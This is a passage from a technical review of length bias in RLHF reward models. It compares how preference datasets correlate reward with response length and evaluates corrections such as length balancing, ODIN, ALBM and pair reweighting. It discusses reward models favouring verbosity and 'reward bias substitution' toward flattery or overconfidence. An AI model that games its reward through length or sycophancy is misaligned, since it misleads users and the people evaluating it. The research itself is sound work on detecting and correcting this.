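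Other versions of UltraFeedback have only one pair per prompt, with the highest-rated answer as chosen and one of the other three as rejected. This changes which answers appear in the data and how often, so the longer-preferred rate can differ between versions. A rate for "UltraFeedback" therefore means little without a description of how the pairs were formed. Dong and colleagues report only average lengths, not this rate.

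The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 forums. Both comments in a pair are on the same post, and the preferred one has more upvotes even though it was posted later. Older comments have had longer to collect votes, so without the timing rule the labels would partly reflect which comment came first.

The difference in length is larger in SHP than in HH or UltraFeedback. In the version that Dong and colleagues used, preferred comments average 173.6 tokens, nearly twice the 88.8 of rejected comments. They kept only pairs in which one comment had more than twice the score of the other, and at most five pairs per post, which left 93,301 pairs. This filter may have widened the gap by removing pairs with similar scores, so the averages may not hold for all of SHP.

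Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, compared the lengths of chosen and rejected responses in 14 public datasets, including SHP, UltraFeedback and WebGPT. They found that chosen responses were generally longer and attributed this to human labelers' preference for detail. The evidence for that explanation is weakened because some of the datasets don't simply record human preferences. GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback. The version of HH they used replaces the original chosen replies with GPT-4 answers, so its lengths partly reflect how GPT-4 writes. HC3 is a corpus for comparing human answers with ChatGPT answers. Hu and colleagues also warn that length alone is too simple an explanation of what people prefer.

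The closest published figure to a correlation for either dataset is for UltraRM-13B, a reward model from the UltraFeedback team. Dong and colleagues sampled responses to 2,000 prompts from their own SFT model and found an average within-prompt Pearson coefficient of 0.19 between reward and length. They report eight responses per prompt in the text and 16 in a figure caption, but with 2,000 prompts the average is clearly above zero either way. Their own reward model, trained on a broader mixture, had a coefficient of 0.06.

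UltraRM, the reward model with the 0.19 correlation, was trained on UltraFeedback and three other datasets. According to *UltraFeedback* (2023), which introduced both the dataset and the model, the training data contained 749,702 pairs: 45% from UltraFeedback, 26% from SHP, 16% from the helpful part of HH, and 12% from OpenAI's summary comparisons. In three of these four sources, the chosen responses are longer on average, yet UltraRM has a much lower correlation than the LLaMA-7B model trained on WebGPT.

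None of these papers gives a correlation with length for a reward model trained only on UltraFeedback or only on SHP. Dong and colleagues and Hu and colleagues report no correlation for SteamSHP, a preference model trained on SHP that would be an obvious one to test.

### WebGPT, Stack Exchange and RLCD

Later work on length correlations mostly starts from three measurements by Singhal and colleagues, who chose datasets with very different kinds of label.

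WebGPT has about 19,600 pairs of model-written answers to questions that call for a paragraph or more. People scored the answers, which average 169 tokens. The labels for Stack, the dataset of technical questions, come from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. People wrote the Stack answers, which average 236 tokens, and Singhal and colleagues used 100,000 pairs of them.

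The RLCD dataset contains pairs of responses that a language model wrote to instructions from HH. For each instruction, the model received one prompt for a good response and another with an added phrase, such as a request for unhelpful output. The response to the first prompt was automatically labeled as the chosen one, without anyone comparing the two. If the model happened to write a better response to the "unhelpful" prompt, that response would still be labeled as worse. Singhal and colleagues used the 40,000 pairs about helpfulness, in which responses average only 45 tokens.

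The longer response was chosen in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. Singhal and colleagues trained a LLaMA-7B reward model on each dataset with the Bradley-Terry loss, usually for one or two passes through the data, and stopped when accuracy on held-out pairs no longer improved. The within-prompt correlation between reward score and response length, computed from eight samples per prompt, was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

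They give no confidence intervals. By default they sampled 500 responses per evaluation, which would be about 62 sets of eight. The standard error of each average would then be roughly 0.03 if the true correlation were the same for every prompt. At that size, the difference of 0.05 between WebGPT and RLCD could easily be noise, but the difference of 0.17 between WebGPT and Stack could not. If they sampled 500 prompts instead, even the smaller difference would probably be real.

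The three measurements also differed in their prompts and response lengths. The SFT model's responses averaged 59 tokens for RLCD and 100 for WebGPT, while many of the Stack responses were probably close to the 256-token limit. That may have lowered Stack's correlation, so the sampling could explain part of the gap between Stack and the other two.

### The correlations side by side

The two within-pair averages in the table are calculated from the accuracies that Zhao and colleagues report, and cannot be compared directly with the coefficients from sampled responses.

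| Training data | Longer-preferred rate | Reward model | Responses scored | Length unit | Coefficient | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | LLaMA-7B (Singhal and colleagues) | 8 samples per prompt | Tokens | Pearson, within-prompt | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | LLaMA-7B (Singhal and colleagues) | 8 samples per prompt | Tokens | Pearson, within-prompt | 0.55 |
| RLCD, helpful part | 63.1% | LLaMA-7B (Singhal and colleagues) | 8 samples per prompt | Tokens | Pearson, within-prompt | 0.67 |
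| HH, harmless part | Not reported | LLaMA-7B (Singhal and colleagues) | 8 samples per prompt | Tokens | Pearson, within-prompt | About −0.3 |
| HH | Not reported | Row "BLOOMZ" (Shen and colleagues) | HH evaluation sets | Not stated | Pearson, type not stated | 0.39 |
| HH | Not reported | Row "LLaMA" (Shen and colleagues) | HH evaluation sets | Not stated | Pearson, type not stated | 0.28 |
| HH | Not reported | Row "Alpaca" (Shen and colleagues) | HH evaluation sets | Not stated | Pearson, type not stated | 0.18 |
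| HH (rm-static) | 58% (test pairs) | Qwen2.5-7B (Zhao and colleagues) | Labeled test pairs | Tokens | Within-pair average, calculated | 0.30 |
| HH (rm-static) | 58% (test pairs) | Gemma2-9B (Zhao and colleagues) | Labeled test pairs | Tokens | Within-pair average, calculated | 0.38 |
| UltraFeedback, SHP, HH helpful part, summaries | Not reported | UltraRM-13B (Dong and colleagues) | 8 or 16 samples for each of 2,000 prompts | Not stated | Pearson, within-prompt | 0.19 |
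| UltraFeedback alone | Not reported | None | | | | None reported |
| SHP alone | Not reported | None | | | | None reported |

### Why a small imbalance can give a strong correlation

A longer-preferred rate of 55.7% is not far from even, while a correlation of 0.72 is high. To compare them on one scale, suppose that scores and lengths for each prompt are roughly normally distributed. For a Pearson coefficient ρ, the probability that the longer of two responses gets the higher score is then

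$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

By this calculation, the reward model for WebGPT favors the longer response 76% of the time, compared with 55.7% in the labels. The corresponding figures are 69% and 59.6% for Stack, and 73% and 63.1% for RLCD. The increase is greatest for WebGPT, where the labels are the most balanced.

One reason is that reward model scores are deterministic, while preference labels are noisy. If the longer response is preferred in 55.7% of pairs, a reward model that could detect only which response is longer would score the longer one about 0.23 points higher in every pair. Its predicted probabilities would be correct, but it would rank the longer response first 100% of the time.

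Real reward models also respond to content, and this makes the ranking less consistent. Suppose that among responses to one prompt, the score is b points per token plus a part that is unrelated to length. If the standard deviation of length is s and that of the unrelated part is u, the correlation for a positive b is

$$\rho = \frac{b\,s}{\sqrt{b^2 s^2 + u^2}}$$

If differences in length move the score by 0.2 points (the value of bs) and everything else also moves it by 0.2 points, the correlation is 0.71. If everything else moves it by a full point, the correlation drops to 0.20, even though the effect of length is the same. A high correlation can therefore mean either that length has a large effect or that the reward model has learned little else, and the coefficient alone doesn't show which.

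By this formula, a correlation of 0.72 means that length and whatever varies with it affect the scores about as much as everything else combined. The effect of length is about two-thirds as large as that of everything else for Stack, and about one-fifth as large for UltraRM.

The WebGPT model's accuracy suggests that it had learned little besides a preference for longer responses. It ranked 61.5% of held-out pairs correctly, only 5.8 points more than the 55.7% that always choosing the longer response would have achieved. The difference was about ten points on Stack (70% against 59.6%) and about 17 on RLCD (80% against 63.1%).

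### What happens to individual pairs in training

Singhal and colleagues examined this more directly by tracking individual preference pairs through training. They trained each reward model for five passes through its data, more than they used for the models behind the correlations. After each pass, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and called the difference the model's confidence in that pair. They then averaged the confidence over every pass except the first, whose values were noisy. A large positive average means that the model scored the chosen response well above the rejected one, and a large negative average means the reverse.

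Most averages were near zero and barely changed from one pass to the next, so for most of its training data, the reward model never scored either response clearly higher. One possible reason is human disagreement, since some pairs may have no better response. Another is that the responses differ in ways a 7B model has trouble detecting, such as whether a technical answer is correct.

Next, they grouped the pairs by average confidence and calculated how often the chosen response was the longer one in each group. This rate rose steadily with confidence. If confidence were unrelated to length, the rate would have been about the same in every group (55.7% for WebGPT, for example). The chosen response was usually longer when the model was confident and right, but when it was confident and wrong, the rejected response was usually longer, so the model had mistakenly favored the longer response.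 The pattern was clearest for WebGPT.

The great majority of these models' confident errors favored the longer response, though confident errors could in principle favor the shorter one too. These errors are the most informative part of the result, because a model that recognized good content would also make correct predictions in favor of longer responses if good responses tended to be longer.

The pattern shows that the few strong signals these models learned were either length or something closely tied to it. It doesn't prove that the scores depend on length itself, since extra examples or explanations also make a response longer.

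Singhal and colleagues suggest that a small set of easy pairs has a disproportionate influence on training. The Bradley-Terry loss helps explain how that could happen. For a pair with confidence c, the strength with which the loss pushes the two scores apart is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{c}}$$

This equals 0.5 at a confidence of zero, 0.27 at +1 and 0.73 at −1. Pairs near zero therefore change the model more than pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. If they stay near zero over repeated passes through the data, the likely reason is that learning to rank one pair correctly makes the model worse on another. All pairs share length as a feature, and in WebGPT 55.7% of them increase its weight while the other 44.3% decrease it. The net effect is small, but it keeps increasing the weight during training until the effects of the two groups balance.

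Singhal and colleagues plotted the reward model's average confidence on each preference pair against how much that confidence varied during training. The WebGPT pairs clustered around zero, about equally on both sides, while the Stack and RLCD pairs whose confidence varied most tended to end up on the correct side of zero. Singhal and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models trained on Stack and RLCD could learn features other than length from part of the data. A 13B version was only slightly more accurate in their tests, although larger models might be expected to learn more of these features.

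### Why the longer-preferred rate is a poor predictor

Of the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues measured in the same way, WebGPT has the lowest longer-preferred rate, 55.7%, and the highest correlation between reward and length, 0.72. Stack has a higher rate and the lowest correlation, and RLCD has the highest rate and the second-highest correlation. Three datasets are too few to show that the relation is negative, but they show that the longer-preferred rates of training data can't be used to rank reward models by correlation.

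The rate at which the preferred response is longer counts a one-token difference the same as a 300-token difference. If people prefer longer responses mainly when the difference is large, a dataset with many pairs of near-equal length will have a rate close to 50%, but a reward model can still learn a clear dependence on length from the remaining pairs. The rate also doesn't measure how easily the model can predict the labels without using length.

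The three correlations don't follow the order of the reward models' accuracy either. RLCD's reward model was by far the most accurate and had the largest advantage over always choosing the longer response, but its correlation of 0.67 wasn't the lowest. This suggests that learning other features isn't enough to weaken the correlation. The way RLCD's labels were made may explain the high value. A model asked for a helpful response will tend to elaborate, while one asked for an unhelpful response may be curt or evasive. A reward model that learns to recognize elaboration will rank the pairs well, and its scores will also rise with length. This would be consistent with the correlation still being 0.62 after Singhal and colleagues balanced the lengths of RLCD's pairs.

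### What determines the sign

The sign of the correlation with length depends on the criterion for choosing responses. When the criterion is helpfulness or popularity with readers, as in WebGPT, Stack, RLCD and SHP, chosen responses are more often longer, or longer on average. Refusals, which are short, can be chosen when the criterion is harmlessness.

The labeler alone does not determine whether chosen responses are longer than rejected ones. GPT-4 labeled both UltraFeedback, where chosen responses are 68 tokens longer on average, and a preference dataset based on OpenOrca prompts, where Dong and colleagues report averages of 165.4 tokens for chosen responses and 260.5 for rejected ones. The two datasets use different prompts and different models to write the responses, and a labeler can only choose among the candidates it gets. If a weak model is wordy and a strong one is concise, the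 better response will usually be the shorter one.

Dong and colleagues trained their own reward model on the OpenOrca pairs and two other datasets in which the chosen responses are shorter on average. They suggest that this may partly explain why its scores had a correlation of 0.06 with response length, compared with 0.19 for UltraRM. The two reward models also differ in size and in the language model they started from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

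When a reward model is trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, the correlation between its scores and response length can depend on the type of prompt. About three-quarters of the pairs in HH are for helpfulness and one-quarter for harmlessness. Suppose a reward model trained on all of HH had a within-prompt correlation of +0.5 on helpfulness prompts and −0.3 on harmlessness prompts. Its average correlation would be about 0.3 on a test set with the same proportions, but 0.1 on a test set with equal numbers of each. The first average is close to the values Shen and colleagues report, although they don't give separate results for the two types and other combinations would fit as well. Evaluators of models trained on mixed data should therefore report the correlation for each type of prompt.

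## How changes in training data move the correlation

Singhal and colleagues also altered the preference pairs in WebGPT, Stack and RLCD and retrained their LLaMA-7B reward model each time. This tests the role of the data more directly than comparing datasets does, because the language model, prompts and evaluation stay the same.

### Balancing, filtering and adding pairs

Length balancing removes pairs until length no longer predicts the label. Singhal and colleagues sorted the pairs by the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses, in bins 10 tokens wide. For example, if the chosen response was 20 tokens longer more often than it was 20 tokens shorter, they discarded pairs from the larger group until the two groups were the same size. They did this for every bin, so the longer response was the chosen one half the time, whatever the difference in length.

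Because they found that confident predictions mostly favor the longer response, they tried a second change. They trained an ordinary reward model, recorded its average confidence in each pair, and trained a new model on only the low-confidence pairs, about half of the data.

The last change adds pairs with mismatched responses. Each new pair combines a prompt's rejected response with a response that was chosen for a different prompt. The rejected response is relabeled as chosen, since it at least addresses the right prompt. The extra pairs amounted to 25% of the original data, and adding 50% gave similar results.

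The correlations in the table are again within-prompt Pearson coefficients.

| Training pairs | WebGPT accuracy | WebGPT correlation | Stack accuracy | Stack correlation | RLCD accuracy | RLCD correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% | 0.72 | 70% | 0.55 | 80% | 0.67 |
| Length-balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | 61.9% | −0.09 | 73.1% | 0.62 |
| Low-confidence only | 58.8% | 0.67 | 59.5% | 0.31 | 77.2% | 0.57 |
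| Mismatched pairs added | 62.5% | 0.35 | 72.6% | 0.37 | 80% | 0.43 |

Balancing eliminated the positive correlation on WebGPT and Stack, but it left the WebGPT model little better than guessing. The 95% interval around its accuracy, measured on about 1,600 held-out pairs, runs from roughly 50% to 55%. Some loss is expected, because the held-out pairs are still imbalanced and the model can no longer exploit that. But accuracy on WebGPT fell by 8.9 points, more than the 5.7 points that always picking the longer response gains over guessing. Balancing also shrinks the dataset, because each pair won by the longer response needs a partner won by the shorter one. At most 89% of the WebGPT pairs can remain, 81% of the Stack pairs and 74% of the RLCD pairs. Training on a random subset of the same size would show how much of the lost accuracy comes from having less data.

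Filtering by confidence achieved little. On Stack, accuracy dropped to 59.5%, about the same as always choosing the longer response. When Singhal and colleagues instead removed the central, low-confidence pairs and trained on the rest, the distribution of confidence changed little. They conclude that training on the few remaining pairs tends to be enough to produce the length preference.

Only the mismatched pairs lowered the correlation on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. A change in length balance cannot explain much of this. Even if the longer response lost in 55.7% of the added WebGPT pairs, the share of pairs in the whole dataset where the longer response is preferred would fall only to 53.4%. The added pairs probably trained the model to score responses partly on whether they fit the prompt. That could lower the correlation by reducing the effect of length or by adding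 score differences unrelated to length.

After reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on mismatched pairs, the average response on WebGPT grew to 139 tokens, compared with 230 for the ordinary reward model. On Stack it reached 256 tokens, almost the same as with the ordinary model. On RLCD it reached 112 tokens, compared with 94 for the ordinary model, even though the reward model's correlation with length had fallen from 0.67 to 0.43.

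Reward model accuracy was no better at predicting which responses judges would prefer. The balanced Stack reward model was eight percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one, yet simulated judges preferred responses from the policy trained with it 57% of the time. Those responses averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model. On RLCD, responses from the policy trained with the balanced model won only 44% of comparisons.

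### Why balancing can reverse the sign

Suppose that, given everything about a pair, the log-odds that a labeler prefers the longer response are d. An ideal reward model would learn d as the score gap. Let p be the share of pairs with the same length difference in which the longer response won. If p is above one half, balancing keeps every pair won by the shorter response and a fraction (1 − p)/p of those won by the longer one. This multiplies the odds of the longer response by the same fraction in every pair of that bin, so the log-odds in the balanced data are

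$$d' = d - \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With enough data, training on balanced pairs has the same effect as subtracting a length penalty from the ideal score gap. If the longer response is preferred in 55.7% of pairs before balancing, the penalty is about 0.23 points. A longer response that should win 60% of the time would then win only 54% of the time in the balanced data, and one exactly as good as the shorter response would lose more than half the time.

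If labelers simply liked length, the penalty removes only that preference. But if longer responses won because they contained better information, the penalty removes credit for that information, and the model learns to prefer the shorter of two equally good responses. The correlations of −0.13 on WebGPT and −0.09 on Stack may reflect this overcorrection. If the true correlation were zero, an estimate from 62 sets of eight responses would have a standard error of about 0.05, so the WebGPT correlation is probably negative, while the Stack value could be noise.

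The derivation applies to responses like those in the training pairs, which may explain why balancing barely changed the RLCD correlation. RLCD's pairs came from prompts designed to elicit good and bad responses, but Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation on ordinary samples from an SFT model. In those samples, length can correlate with different features than it does in the training pairs.

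### Separate outputs for quality and length

*ODIN* leaves the pairs alone and changes the loss. Chen and colleagues started from Vicuna-7B, a chat model, and trained on 22,065 OpenAssistant examples. The Bradley-Terry loss uses the sum of the model's two outputs, a quality score and a length score. With ℓ for response length, they add the loss

$$\left|\rho(r_Q,\ell)\right| - \rho(r_L,\ell)$$

which pushes the quality score's Pearson correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards 1. Another term makes the weights of the two outputs as close to perpendicular as possible. Since a quality output with zero weights would satisfy both terms, the researchers also normalize the weights. After training, they discard the length output and use only the quality score.

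On the test pairs, the Kendall coefficient fell from 0.422 for the ordinary reward model to 0.008 for the quality score, whose Pearson and Spearman coefficients were −0.03 and 0.006. Accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.2%. Without the perpendicular weights, the Kendall coefficient was −0.04 and accuracy matched the ordinary model's 70.1%, so most of the reduction in correlation comes from the correlation penalty.

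That penalty acts on a pooled correlation, so a network can reduce the penalty by lowering all its scores for prompts that attract long responses. Doing so does not change the Bradley-Terry loss. The pooled correlation could therefore almost vanish while the model still scored the longer response higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 66% in the labels.

The quality score was still useful in reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues compared models trained on it (the ODIN models) with models trained on the ordinary score minus a fixed penalty per token, choosing models whose responses had similar average lengths. Eight students rated responses to 60 prompts and preferred the ODIN models at every length tested.

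### Letting the prompt decide how much length counts

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, object that balancing and ODIN treat length the same way for every question, although some questions call for a long answer. Their method, ALBM, adds a third output that depends only on the prompt and sets the weight of the length score:

$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + p(x)\,r_L(x,y)$$

They trained four reward models on WebGPT, all from Vicuna-7B, and reported error rates separately for pairs in which the shorter response was chosen and for the rest. The last column in the table is calculated from those rates, assuming that the longer response was chosen in 55.7% of test pairs.

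| Reward model | Accuracy | Spearman correlation | Errors when longer chosen | Errors when shorter chosen | Longer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% | 73% |
| Length-balanced | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% | 48% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% | 48% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% | 59% |

The ordinary model favors longer responses far more often than the labelers did. Balancing and ODIN favor them less often than the labelers did, and their errors more than double on pairs where the labelers preferred the longer response. ALBM comes closest to the labelers' rate. Its reported correlation with length is −0.02, even though it scores the longer response higher 59% of the time, which implies an average correlation within pairs of about 0.19. Bu and colleagues don't state whether their coefficient is pooled across prompts. If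 it is, differences between prompts could explain the discrepancy.

They call pairs in which the shorter response won "length-neutral" and the others "length-sensitive". They describe these as types of question, but the split depends on which response won. A question that needs a detailed answer goes in the length-neutral group whenever the longer answer was worse, so the error rates don't directly show how a model handles questions that call for detail.

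To test this more directly, Bu and colleagues took questions from several Reddit forums in SHP, lengthened one response in each pair and shortened the other, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy changed. ALBM's sensitivity to length varied between forums roughly in line with the correlation between length and human ratings. The ordinary model was more sensitive than ALBM in every forum.

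ALBM's accuracy advantage over the ordinary model is small and depends on the starting model. On the same data, ALBM was 1.2 points less accurate than the ordinary model when both started from LLaMA-3-8B, and 0.3 points less accurate when both started from Vicuna-13B. With Vicuna-13B, ODIN lowered the correlation only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.23, yet accuracy fell from 63.3% to 58.7%. Corrections may also fail to work on other data. The length-balanced model had a correlation of 0.32 on rm-static, which Bu and colleagues describe as an out-of-distribution test.

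After reinforcement learning with the ordinary reward model, responses averaged 261 tokens. GPT-4o compared these responses with those from the other versions. The balanced version's responses averaged 125 tokens, winning 25% of comparisons and losing 45%. ALBM's responses averaged 228 tokens, winning 37% and losing 28%.

### Pairs that differ only in length or only in content

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, created new pairs instead of selecting existing ones. They sampled 50,000 pairs in which the chosen response was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the responses. Some rewrites kept the meaning but changed the length, for example by adding or removing filler. Others kept the length but changed the content, for example by replacing facts or removing details.

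An existing reward model may prefer a long response A to a short response B, but prefer B once A is shortened to B's length without changing its meaning. Kim and colleagues take such reversals as evidence that length decided the original ranking. They required more than half of a pair's length-altered comparisons to reverse, and 47% of pairs met this criterion. For these pairs, they trained the reward model to prefer B to the shortened A, and the original A to a version of the same length with worse content. This method produced about 412,000 training pairs.

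The labels in the first kind of pair may be wrong because they come from the reward model's own reversals, not from people. Labelers may have preferred A for its content, and a 3B reward model may fail to detect that content in condensed form. In that case, the new label trains the model on a false preference.

The main test used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Kim and colleagues kept only pairs in which the preferred response was much shorter. Their training raised the reward model's accuracy on these pairs from 24.9% to 49.3%, where guessing would get 50%. A version of ODIN built on the same 3B model got 46.3%. Accuracy on the first version of RewardBench was also near chance, at 48.6% before and 50.6% after, and in its chat category it fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. The reward model no longer strongly favors long responses, but these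 results are little evidence that it judges content instead.

Reinforcement learning gave more encouraging results. Using the retrained reward model instead of the original raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 19.0% to 37.2% and the unadjusted rate from 28.5% to 32.6%. Responses were a little over half as long. Kim and colleagues show plots in which the scores depend much less on length, but they give no correlation coefficients.

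### Reweighting pairs by their measured effect

*Patterning in Practice* keeps all the original pairs but gives each its own weight in the loss. It measures the result with RM-Bench, where correct and incorrect responses each come in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct response is longer or more heavily formatted in the Easy split, the incorrect one is in the Hard split, and the styles match in the Normal split. A reward model that relies on length will do well on Easy and badly on Hard.

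The researchers first trained Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, on 74,508 pairs from the Skywork preference dataset. They then sampled many slightly different versions of the trained network and recorded how the loss on each training pair varied together with the losses on the benchmark. For a benchmark loss φ and a training pair z with loss ℓ_z, the susceptibility is

$$\chi_z(\phi) = -\operatorname{Cov}(\phi,\ \ell_z - L)$$

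where L is the average training loss. A negative value means that giving the pair more weight should reduce the benchmark loss. From these values they calculated weights that should raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard, and retrained the model. About 5% of pairs got negative weights, which they implemented by swapping the chosen and rejected responses.

Averaged over five training runs, accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on Hard and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on Easy, which shrank the gap between them from 45 points to 17. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points on Normal, where the styles match, and by 1.4 points on RewardBench 2. These figures are accuracies, not correlations between score and length, and the researchers chose the weights using RM-Bench itself. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, although they also consulted it when choosing their settings.

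Weights based on length alone did not reproduce this result. When compared with weights of similar size, they overshot so far that accuracy was higher on Hard than on Easy, and they lost much more on RewardBench 2. A pair's effect on the length preference evidently depends on more than the length of its responses.

The full method lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on the Easy version of RM-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but deserve a real answer. The researchers suspected 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen response was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, and more than a quarter had swapped labels. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the loss of accuracy from 44 points to 13 and kept the improvement on Hard. These pairs had trained the model to prefer a helpful answer to a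 needless refusal, and the method had treated much of that preference as a preference for length.

Separate targets for each subject area also avoided most of this damage. Accuracy on the same prompts fell by only 1.7 points, but the improvement on Hard was smaller, at 10.2 points, and the loss on RewardBench 2 grew to 4.3 points.

### Recognising a failed correction

Lower accuracy is the most obvious warning sign, but an overall figure can mislead. If the test labels favor longer responses, a model that stops using length may lose accuracy even when it judges content as well as before. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs where the longer response won and pairs where the shorter one won shows where the errors are. Equal accuracy in both groups isn't necessarily the goal, since a model that guesses at random achieves that too.

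A change in training data can plausibly turn the correlation negative for harmlessness, where a short refusal can be the best response. For requests for explanations or instructions, a negative correlation suggests that the correction for length has gone too far, particularly if people prefer the longer response much more often than the model scores it higher.

An average over all prompts can hide errors on prompts that need a detailed answer. To find these errors, an evaluator should group prompts by the kind of answer they need before looking at which response won. Useful test pairs would include a complete answer and one that omits a necessary step, or a helpful answer and an unnecessary refusal.

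### When other features replace length

Removing a reward model's preference for length can also make its other weaknesses more important, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. Suppose a correction subtracts the estimated contribution of length from each score. On the responses used for the estimate, length then has zero weight and the other features keep their weights. Reinforcement learning then produces different responses, in which those other features can become more common because they still raise the score.

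Response length is often linked to other features. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 language model responses to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter on average, after adjustment for the model and prompt. Rewarding shorter responses could therefore also reward flattery.

One experiment tested the effect of a length penalty by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model, with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. Raising the penalty from 0 to 8 points cut average length from 204 to 170 tokens and raised the model's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change, and flattery didn't change significantly. Training without the penalty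 left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

The explanation is less certain. Expressions of doubt take up words, so a model penalized for length may drop them and sound more confident even if the reward model has no preference for confidence. The experiment also applied its penalty during reinforcement learning instead of changing the reward model's training data. It shows that suppressing length can cause other problems, but not that reward models trained on balanced pairs will cause the same ones.

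Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no measurement on a fixed set of test responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution. They construct four cases with identical test results but different starting models, and reinforcement learning leads to a different outcome in each. They recommend checking length, confidence and flattery in the responses that best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning produces. None of the 30 published works they reviewed reported enough information to rule out substitution.

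### Comparing mixtures of data

Few experiments change the mixture of preference datasets while keeping the language model fixed. The closest is Singhal and colleagues' comparison of WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. However, those datasets differed in the number of training pairs as well as in prompts and response lengths, and the responses scored for Stack came from a different SFT model.

The weights in *Patterning in Practice* offer some evidence of how the parts of a single mixture affect the correlation. The method gave less weight to Magpie Ultra, a part of the Skywork data whose chosen responses came from an instruction-tuned model and whose rejected responses came from a base model. It gave more weight to OffsetBias, whose pairs were designed to counter preferences for style. The researchers did not retrain the model without either source, so these weights are predictions of each source's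 influence, not measured effects on the correlation.

The effect of a change in data also depends on the language model, so a result for one mixture and model may not hold for another model, even with identical pairs. Reusing the weights from Gemma 2 9B raised accuracy on Hard by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B.

For a cleaner comparison, researchers could train the same language model on equal numbers of pairs from each source and from several mixtures, then score the same responses with every resulting reward model. Each mixture would need several training runs because results vary by chance. Across the five reweighted Gemma 2 9B models, accuracy on Hard had a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

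## Recent open reward models and the effect of model size

The same change in training data can affect reward models very differently when they are built from different language models, so it helps to compare finished reward models on identical responses. Fein and colleagues did this with five open models. Skywork trained three of them, all from its 2025 Skywork-Reward-V2 series, with the same pipeline on Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where 0.6B and 8B are the number of parameters in billions. The research institute AllenAI built the fourth from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. OpenAssistant built the fifth, released in 2023, from DeBERTa-v3-large, an older language model with roughly 0.4 billion parameters.

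### Five models on the same responses

The pooled correlations in the table use the responses in RewardBench 2. The within-prompt correlations use 64 candidate responses to each of 512 AlpacaEval instructions and 807 school mathematics questions from GSM8K.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 accuracy | RewardBench 2, pooled Spearman (95% interval) | AlpacaEval, within-prompt Pearson | GSM8K, within-prompt Pearson |
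|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.4% | 0.611 (0.597 to 0.624) | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8% | 0.465 (0.447 to 0.482) | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 79.8% | 0.369 (0.350 to 0.389) | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.4% | 0.296 (0.275 to 0.316) | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.4% | 0.267 (0.247 to 0.289) | 0.134 | 0.022 |

On RewardBench 2, the more accurate a model is, the lower its correlation with length. DeBERTa barely separates chosen responses from rejected ones, with average scores of 0.514 and 0.509, and its scores correlate with length more strongly than any other model's. The more accurate models may have lower correlations because content accounts for more of the variation in their scores. The developers of the newer models also tried to remove the preference for long responses from their training data, which may have contributed. Five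 models, three of them from one developer, are too few to separate the two explanations.

The pattern does not hold within prompts. Skywork-Llama-8B has the lowest pooled correlation but the second-highest correlation on AlpacaEval. The rank correlation between those two columns is only 0.3.

The AlpacaEval correlations are all much smaller than the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found for reward models trained on WebGPT, Stack or RLCD. If scores and lengths are roughly normally distributed, the longer of two responses gets the higher score about 55% of the time with DeBERTa, 54% with Skywork-Llama-8B and 48% with AllenAI-Llama-8B, compared with 76% for the WebGPT model.

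Small correlations still matter when there are many candidates. Under the same assumption, the highest of 64 scores is about 2.3 standard deviations above the prompt's average, and the expected length of that response is 2.3ρ standard deviations above the average length. The selected response would be about 0.39 standard deviations longer than average with DeBERTa, 0.31 longer with Skywork-Llama-8B and 0.14 shorter with AllenAI-Llama-8B.

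Fein and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the within-prompt correlations. The standard errors would be about 0.006 on AlpacaEval and 0.004 on GSM8K if the true correlation were the same for every prompt, and about 0.014 and 0.011 if it varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3. Under either assumption, all five AlpacaEval correlations are clearly different from zero, but on GSM8K only DeBERTa's is. The other four GSM8K correlations are within about 0.03 of zero and could be mostly noise under the second assumption.

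### Pooled and within-prompt results on the same candidates

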